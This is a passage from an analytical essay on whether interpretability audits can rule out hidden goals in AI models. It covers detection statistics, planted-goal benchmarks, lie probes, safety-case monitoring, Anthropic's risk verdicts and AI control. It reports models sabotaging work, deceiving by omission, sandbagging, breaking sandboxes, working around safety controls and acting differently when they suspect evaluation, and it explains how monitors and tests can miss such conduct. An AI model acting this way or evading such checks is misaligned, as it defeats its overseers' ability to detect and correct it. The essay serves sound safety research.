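Neither figure measures how likely a search with interpretability tools is to find a hidden goal. An investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs overall, and adding a sparse autoencoder helped little for any group. One correct guess in ten counted as success, and the investigator could not report finding nothing, so the benchmark does not test whether an auditor would have been suspicious enough to raise an alarm.

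The autoencoder did help in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator's score rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. On a model that cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the autoencoder also produced relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The first three conditions seem to have held, and the search failed at the fourth.

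Counting failures like this at each step could make the multiplied estimate less of a guess. Suppose researchers plant 50 goals, train a probe on examples of each, and find a clear direction for 40. The dictionary has a matching feature for 24 of those 40, the test prompts activate 17 of the 24, and blind reviewers recognise 12 of the 17. The rates for the four conditions are 0.80, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.71, which multiply to about 0.24, so the search finds 24% of the goals. The first rate is the least certain, because a probe's success doesn't prove that the model has a single feature for the goal.

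### How many planted goals are enough

A perfect score on a few planted goals does not show that a search has near-perfect sensitivity. If a search has sensitivity *s* and each detection is independent, the chance that it finds all *n* goals is *s*ⁿ. A search with 74% sensitivity would find 10 out of 10 about 5% of the time, and a less sensitive one would do so less often. Finding 10 out of 10 therefore supports a sensitivity of at least about 74% at 95% confidence.

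The general formula for this lower limit is 0.05^(1/*n*). The last column below applies the limit to a 10% prior with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Planted goals, all found | Lower limit on sensitivity (95% confidence) | Probability of a hidden goal after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 61% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 99% | 0.1% |

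If a search finds every goal in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of goals, except in very small samples. Supporting a sensitivity of 99% therefore takes about 300 detections in a row. With one miss, it takes about 470 tests in total. Finding 9 of 10 goals supports a sensitivity of only 61%.

These limits are deliberately cautious. Someone who initially considered every sensitivity from 0 to 1 equally likely would estimate an average sensitivity of 11/12, or 92%, after 10 successes in 10 tests. With that estimate, a single search that found nothing would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal to 1.0%, instead of the 2.9% given by the cautious limit. The cautious limit seems more suitable for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but readers should know which figure a developer has used.

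*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a test on models with planted goals, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers trained a new sparse autoencoder on the part of the activations that a reference dictionary didn't explain. The feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six runs, though six is a small sample.

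By the formula, six successes in six runs support a sensitivity of at least 61%, but the runs came from only two models with three random seeds each, so they were probably not independent. The researchers also ranked features by how much their responses differed between texts where the goal was active and control texts, and they had to know the goal to choose those texts. The experiment is good evidence that the unexplained part of the activations can contain a recoverable goal, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor would find an unknown one.

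Larger benchmarks have a similar problem. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If a search found the behaviour in all 56 models, and the results were independent, the lower limit on its success rate would be 95%. If success depended entirely on the behaviour and not on how the model had learnt it, there would be only 14 independent tests, and the limit would be 81%.

Researchers also need harmless models to measure the false-alarm rate. In another blind game, Anthropic had a human auditor and an automated agent examine five models and predict which were saboteurs. Three had learnt to sabotage work, for example by deleting data, mainly when Anthropic's own staff were using them. The other two were harmless. Even a perfect score would support only a sensitivity of at least 37% and a false-alarm rate of at most 78%. Anthropic did not train the saboteurs to evade the audit, and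 auditors may detect a smaller share of saboteurs that resist inspection.

### Why planted goals may be easier to find

More tests make the estimate for planted goals more precise, but they don't show whether that estimate also applies to a goal that arose in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a goal by *narrow fine-tuning*, training an existing model further on data about one subject.

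Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model further on a narrow topic can leave an obvious trace. They ran 33 models trained this way, and the models they were made from, on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations on the first five tokens. The average difference in activations between a model and its original version revealed what the extra training was about. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the researchers translated this difference into words, and the results included "culinary". When they amplified the difference and added it to the model's activations, the model wrote about baking in reply to unrelated prompts.

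An AI investigator that saw these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only talk to the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Planted goals can therefore make the third condition too easy to meet. If the goal's subject shows up in the activations on random text, a searcher doesn't have to find the situation that triggers the goal. A natural goal that is active only in rare situations might leave no such trace.

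Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, since every example in the training data is about the same subject. Mixing ordinary text into the data mostly removed the trace, although some models then learnt the intended behaviour less well. Like any comparison between versions of a model, the method works only if the earlier version lacks the goal, and a developer may not know when in training the goal first appeared.

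Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a goal is planted affects how easy it is to find. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was usually harder to find with the method that mixed it into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

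They then trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, a technique called distillation. Their main tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, a null result would lower a 10% prior to 6.4% for a directly trained model and 8.9% for a distilled one. Yet both kinds of model would show the quirk about equally often when tested.

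Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style that made quirks easier to find, and that the distilled models did not inherit that style. But mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect in their experiments, unlike in those of Minder and colleagues. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another, so there is no simple way to correct a rate measured on one kind of planted goal. The models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the exact rates probably don't apply to larger models, but the differences between training methods were large enough to give a reason to distrust any benchmark that uses only one.

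A natural goal may also be rarer or more diffuse than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 demonstrations for each behaviour in one of their training methods, and checked that every model showed its planted behaviour more than the original model did. That check would exclude a goal that is active only once in a million conversations. They also acknowledge that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find than planted ones.

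### A test on behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, although the range is actually 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names were causing the mistake.

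Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases automatically. They then gave another AI system, the predictor, a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. The predictor could read the target model's activations with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. This was true for two target models and for predictors from three developers.

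The same types of tool had helped auditors find planted quirks. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted quirk often appears as something out of place, such as a secret word that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely connect it with the behaviour. When changing the prompt did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

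This is a good reason not to assume that success with planted quirks carries over to natural behaviours, but it is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because the predictor had to judge the effect of a change to a prompt rather than discover a goal. A model that secretly favoured some company might represent that company in conversations that never mentioned it, which would look out of place as a planted quirk does. The researchers also let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Some of the effects may have been impossible to predict without an experiment, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done.

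### Probes and goals that depend on the context

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their lie-detecting probes on eight models with planted goals. For five of the models, the transformer probe ranked a random false denial above a random honest one 90.4% to 99.7% of the time. The rates for the other three were 83%, 81% and 63%. Guessing would give 50%.

One model promoted an invented cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. When the user was a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials and 2% of its honest ones. When the user was a free-tier customer, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials that it had the goal, with the same false-alarm rate. If the prior probability of a hidden goal were 10%, a null result would lower it to about 0.7% in tests with business customers and leave it at 10% in tests with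 free-tier customers.

An auditor might not know that the type of customer mattered. If there were a 10% chance that the audit included a business customer, its sensitivity would be 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 11%, and a null result would lower the probability of a hidden goal only to 9.1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with a free-tier user, the model takes on a persona that doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the model wouldn't be lying and the probe's negative result would be correct, but the model would still promote Bird Labs to business customers.

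The lowest-scoring model had learnt to underperform in mathematics. Its score rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers think the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. An auditor with such an example would usually have found the problem already.

The experiment was easier than a real audit in another way, because the researchers asked each model about its specific goal. An auditor who didn't know the goal could ask about a thousand possible goals, but with a false-alarm rate of 2% per question, an honest model would produce about 20 false alarms. The researchers also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, and only the honest denials that the monitor did not flag. This made the labels more reliable but may have removed the harder cases.

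### Why the measured rates could be too low

The same probes did well on some lies that nobody had planted. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on such answers from six models. The probes scored at least 98% on every model except the smallest. They were trained mostly on artificial conversations, so this is evidence that a detector trained on artificial examples can work on natural ones. However, the test used only answers that another AI system judged clearly true or clearly false, and it required the models to say something false. It therefore doesn't show that a probe would find a goal nobody had asked about.

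A natural goal could also be easier to find than a planted one because it affects more of what the model does. Narrow fine-tuning may add a behaviour that appears only with one subject. A goal that guided a model through long and varied tasks would probably be active more often, which would give a dictionary more chances to learn it and auditors more chances to see it. This argument is weaker for a goal that the model would act on only when a rare opportunity arose.

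Some benchmarks also give auditors worse tools than a developer would have. *AuditBench* used sparse autoencoders that another organisation had published for the original Llama model before anyone planted the behaviours. Those autoencoders may have no feature for a new behaviour, whereas a developer could train one on the finished model. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write only 25,000 tokens before submitting its guesses. A stronger investigator with more tokens might do much better on the same models.

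None of this establishes whether natural goals are easier or harder to find than planted ones, so an estimate of sensitivity should include that doubt. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its test results on planted goals apply to natural ones, and that if they don't, the search's sensitivity to natural goals is only 0.2. If the search found 10 of 10 planted goals, the cautious limit of 0.74 gives an average sensitivity of 0.47, and a null result lowers a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal to 5.8%. If it found 300 of 300, the average sensitivity rises to about 0.6 and a null result lowers the probability to 4.5%. If the developer had been certain that the 300 tests applied to natural goals, the probability would have fallen to 0.1%.

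After the first few dozen tests, the developer would learn more by planting different kinds of goal than by planting more of the same kind. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many ways, including distilled ones, and reporting how strongly each model shows its quirk. If the detection rate stayed high across all these models, the developer would have a better reason to expect a similar rate for a goal that arose naturally. If the rate varied as much as it did in their experiments, the lowest rates would probably be the safest to use.

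## What developers and researchers conclude from finding nothing

When developers decide whether to release a model, they have no reliable figure for how often their search would find a hidden goal that arose naturally. In a 2024 note, Anthropic imagined how a developer could still use interpretability to justify a release. The main sources for Anthropic's actual judgements are its system cards, the reports on capability and safety tests that it publishes with new models.

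### A safety case built on features

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The note sketches one for a future model that might be able both to cause a catastrophe and to behave well until its release. The sketch is not company policy, and its experimental results are imaginary and deliberately optimistic. Anthropic did not think the sketch fully dealt with the risk.

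In the sketch, the developer trains dictionaries on every layer of the model. Researchers list concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas and malign plans, and look for matching features in two ways. They use a weaker model, which they have no reason to suspect, to label all the features. They also see which features become active when they instruct or steer the model being studied to misbehave. Then they sort the results by hand. A feature for deception is of moderate concern, since it is often active for innocent reasons, but a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern.

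The developer then monitors these features whenever anyone uses the model, and ends the session if a high-concern feature becomes active. The developer therefore only has to show that the model can't act on a hidden goal without activating a high-concern feature, not that it has no hidden goal.

Monitoring meets one of the four conditions for a successful search. Nobody has to guess what triggers the goal, because the monitor reads the activations in the situation where the model acts. The other three conditions still apply, and a feature can be on the monitor's list only if someone has already recognised what it means.

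A monitor has several chances to detect a long plan. If sabotage takes 20 steps and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of detecting each, it detects at least one 98.8% of the time. If there is also a 30% chance that the dictionary lacks the feature, in which case the monitor misses all 20 steps, the overall chance of detection falls to 69%.

False alarms are a serious problem for this design. The developer is supposed to withdraw the model if high-concern features activate more than a handful of times. If people use the model for a billion sessions and "a handful" means five, a harmless model avoids withdrawal only if it causes at most one false alarm per 200 million sessions. Yet Anthropic expects a feature for harmful intent to activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. A threshold high enough to ignore all such fiction would probably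 also miss some real plans.

### How the developer would validate the monitor

The sketch relies on tests with model organisms and includes no claim that features correctly describe how the model thinks. Researchers build three models to represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. Other researchers run the whole procedure on these models without knowing how the first group trained them. In the imagined result, at least one high-concern feature is active whenever a model misbehaves, and none is active in harmless situations. Switching the features off prevents the misbehaviour, which is evidence that they help cause it.

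Three successes out of three would show, at 95% confidence, only that sensitivity is at least 37%. Recording hundreds of misdeeds by the same three models would not help much, since the test would still cover only three goals.

The sketch uses *backdoors* to deal with features the dictionary never learned. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that a particular trigger sets it off. Researchers measure how many training examples it takes to plant one reliably, and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. They assume that a deliberately planted backdoor needs fewer examples than a goal that arises naturally. A dictionary trained on enough text to include a feature for the backdoor should then include one for the natural goal too.

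For example, if a backdoor needs 250 examples and an autoencoder needs 50, the autoencoder would have to train on at least a fifth of the model's training text. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 250 one-token examples amount to one token in 40 billion. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoder's dictionary would also need roughly 40 billion live features to have an even chance of including such a rare concept. Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment might require an unreasonable number of samples or features. The comparison also covers only goals learnt from the original training text, so it would reveal little about a goal that formed in later training.

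As a final test of the whole procedure, a red team tries to build a misaligned model that escapes detection, and a blue team tries to catch it. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team monitors. It also has to explain how such a model could plausibly arise in training. In the imagined result, the blue team wins every round.

Anthropic asks how to count a game in which the red team wins one round, the blue team improves its method, and the blue team then wins every later round. If there are nine later rounds, the new method has a sensitivity of at least 72% at 95% confidence. Counting the defeat as well lowers that limit to 61%. Neither figure is close to the 99% needed to reduce a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal to 0.1%, and building hundreds of varied models for further rounds could be very expensive. The blue team might also learn to catch only the kinds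 of model that red teams know how to build.

The sketch also uses interpretability to make behavioural tests harder to cheat. Researchers tell the model either that it is being tested or that nobody is watching, and steer features related to truth so that it treats the statement as true. If it behaves equally well in both cases, it probably isn't behaving well only for the test. This argument fails if steering doesn't make the model treat the statement as true, or if it disturbs the activations so much that the model detects something unusual.

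### What Anthropic has looked for in its own models

In several assessments, Anthropic used interpretability to investigate behaviour it had already seen. For Claude Opus 4.5, it monitored features to follow up a case where the model deceived by leaving out something relevant. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and graphs of how features influence one another to investigate the model's behaviour.

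In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was for approved users. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

These positive findings help explain why a model did something, but they are weaker evidence about how reliably the tools would detect a hidden goal. When researchers already have an example of bad behaviour, they know which tokens to examine and roughly which concepts to look for, but they know neither when they search for an unknown goal.

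The monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, was closer to an open search. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes an autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". Later that month, Anthropic used a similar method for Claude Opus 4.7, sampling transcripts during training and checking them for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work).

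If such a check finds nothing, the result is mainly evidence about those concepts in those transcripts. Suppose a model plots against its developer in one transcript in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 transcripts then has about a 10% chance of including a case. Even if the check catches every case in the sample, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, finding nothing would lower the probability that the model plots this way only from 10% to about 9.6%.

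Researchers can also look for the wrong concepts. In another experiment on Mythos Preview, they steered the model along directions for emotions. Steering toward positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent, and steering toward negative emotions made them less frequent. A reviewer looking for alarming labels would probably have ignored a feature for cheerfulness, although it was evidently relevant to whether the model did damage.

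In an experiment similar to the steering test in the sketch, Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and the model became more deceptive. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. Some of the change may have come from disturbing the activations. Still, the result is a reason to rely less on the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests, and researchers could not have obtained it by reading transcripts alone.

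### From finding nothing to "low" risk

Anthropic states its overall verdicts on misalignment in words, such as "low", and doesn't derive them from a single search. Its verdict for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was "very low". The system card's summary originally read "low", but Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the main text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, compared the model with Fable 5 and reported "no new concerning alignment properties".

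A comparison like this carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. If Fable 5 had a hidden goal that the tools couldn't detect, and Opus 5 had the same goal, the tools would find nothing new in Opus 5.

In September, the verdict for the next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was "low rather than very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. External tests had also found Mythos 5.1 using a weakness in its sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, to read files outside it. So Anthropic became less confident because of its models' behaviour, which earlier null results had not ruled out.

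The same card reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered, apparently to finish the user's task. This is a small positive control, because it shows that the monitors can detect some rare misbehaviour. A model hiding its actions would be harder to catch, though, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing secret side tasks without detection.

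If monitors detected every case of strategic deception, finding none in a million completions would suggest a rate below about 3 in a million. If they detected only one case in ten, that upper limit would be about 30 in a million.

Interpretability has a supporting role in this card. The analyses of the model's internals appear in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, next to a discussion of possible sandbagging, so they serve partly as a check on whether the behavioural results can be trusted.

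Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the wider argument. It concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", on four grounds:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce misalignment makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
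- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are reasonably independent. Suppose the first three grounds leave a 2% chance of such misalignment, and the alignment assessment has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The assessment then needs a sensitivity of about 53% if "very unlikely" means a 1% chance, and about 95% if it means 0.1%. Readers can't tell how sensitive the assessment has to be unless they know what probability "very unlikely" stands for.

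The first ground is also not fully independent of the fourth. Anthropic believes that its earlier models had no such misalignment partly because it assessed them and found none. If those assessments had the same blind spot as the current one, they add little to it. People's long use of the earlier models is separate evidence, although a goal that a model would act on only when a rare opportunity arose might not have shown up there either.

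For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, Anthropic instead claims that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Many of the hidden goals that are hardest to detect are of this kind. Anthropic acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, kept the "low" verdict, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites the August report for it. Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasised an automated behavioural audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far, though Anthropic added that its alignment testing "still has limits". Even a perfect score on the audit would not be much evidence against a hidden goal.

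In the outside evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not attempt to assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties, so its evaluation was not a second search for hidden goals.

Behavioural evidence may be getting weaker. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may have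 suspected a test more often. Anthropic again judged the risk to be low, drawing on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, external tests and interpretability research.

Outside readers disagree somewhat about such verdicts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides mostly by feel. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the conclusions about an earlier model were more confident than the methods justified. One reason it gives is that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

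### Amodei's goal and Nanda's reply

In his 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted developers to be able to give a model something like a brain scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

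A null result may not be reassuring even if the tools detect most problems. If they found 60% of hidden goals and had a false-alarm rate of 5%, a null result would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal to about 4.5%. The detection rate for hidden goals could also be much lower than the rate for all problems. If one problem in a hundred were a hidden goal, tools could find 99% of all problems and still miss every hidden goal.

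In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that people who expect more from interpretability than from behavioural tests demand rigour from the tests and overlook equally basic problems with interpretability. Their argument is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its developers want to hear, but faking the computation behind those answers would probably be much harder. Nanda used to accept this argument.

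Nanda's main objection is that when researchers find no evidence of a deceptive circuit, they can't tell whether they missed one. But they may also find such evidence, so he is fairly optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, though he thinks a failure to demonstrate it tells us little. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the tidier, more interpretable part of a model, but he is not sure.

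He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even if a search were this good, tests with planted goals could hardly prove it. Researchers would have to find about 3,000 independent planted goals without a miss to show that the search had a sensitivity of 99.9%, and they would still need a reason to think the result applied to natural goals.

Nanda doesn't expect behavioural methods to reach this standard either. He is least confident about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, since they could, for instance, inspect every feature in detail. Unless they succeed, he recommends combining imperfect methods. He thinks interpretability is worth including if its mistakes differ from those of the other methods.

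Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, suggested more concretely that it might be enough to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and fill the gaps with other techniques. If those figures applied to hidden goals, one look would detect an existing hidden goal 81% of the time, and finding nothing would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal to about 2.2%. Looking again would not reveal the 10% of concepts that the tool never picks up, which could easily include rare goals.

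Readers of Nanda's essay argued that a released model's internals could be more trustworthy, relative to its words, than experiments suggest. Companies put great effort into making released models sound friendly, while researchers put much less into the outputs of model organisms. Asking a model about its goals might therefore work better in experiments than on real products.

Another argument is meant to avoid the difficulty of proving a negative. If a detector caught every intentional lie, and every deceptive scheme involved lying, a model that never set off the detector could not be scheming. The first premise requires a sensitivity close to 1 for every kind of lie. The second is doubtful because a model can deceive people by omission, as Opus 4.5 did, which gives a detector that reads statements no false statement to flag. A capable model might also reach a deceptive plan through general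 problem-solving, with no step that looks deceptive on its own.

### Selected successes

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. He thought it consisted largely of illustrative and selected examples, and that these were useful for science but did not show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods at finding and fixing problems in models.

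His criticism matters even more for null results. If researchers present ten impressive features, readers learn that the tool can find such things, but not whether it found ten out of ten or ten out of a thousand. The strength of a null result depends on that proportion. The auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic later ran partly answers the objection, because the teams didn't know the answer, but it tested only one planted objective.

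Independent researchers have since reported many failures of sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind made this research a lower priority after its own negative results. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader hoped that people deciding whether to deploy a system would consider these stress tests as well as the successes. A system card could help them do this by listing, next to each null result, how often the same procedure had found or missed planted goals.

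### Safety measures that assume the worst

Researchers who work on *AI control* design safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it. For example, a weaker but more trusted model might check every action and block anything suspicious. Most of this research does not involve trying to find out whether the model has a hidden goal.

The probability of a catastrophe from a hidden goal is the probability that the goal exists multiplied by the probability that it then leads to a catastrophe. If these are 10% and 1%, the result is 0.1%. If a hidden goal would certainly lead to catastrophe without control, a developer that relied only on a search would need a sensitivity of about 99.1% to reach the same 0.1% after finding nothing. With control keeping the second probability at 1%, a search with a sensitivity of 50% would still be useful, because a null result would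 lower the total from 0.1% to about 0.055%.

A developer can reasonably call the risk low even if its searches for hidden goals are poor, because the verdict then depends mostly on the safeguards. Readers should not take a "low" verdict as a claim that the model has no hidden goal.

Control researchers disagree with Nanda about which methods to rely on. He considers reading a model's written reasoning one of the easier ways to make progress. One of them replied that the models most in need of control may reason in a form that people can't read, so control researchers have mostly assumed that this method is unavailable. This researcher also doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince others that the model was deceptive, which could matter if a developer had to justify an expensive decision to withdraw the model.

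Control has a similar problem with null results. To estimate the 1%, a developer has to test its safeguards against a model that is trying to get past them. If no attack succeeds, the model may have deliberately performed badly, in which case the developer would underestimate how often a real attack would get through.
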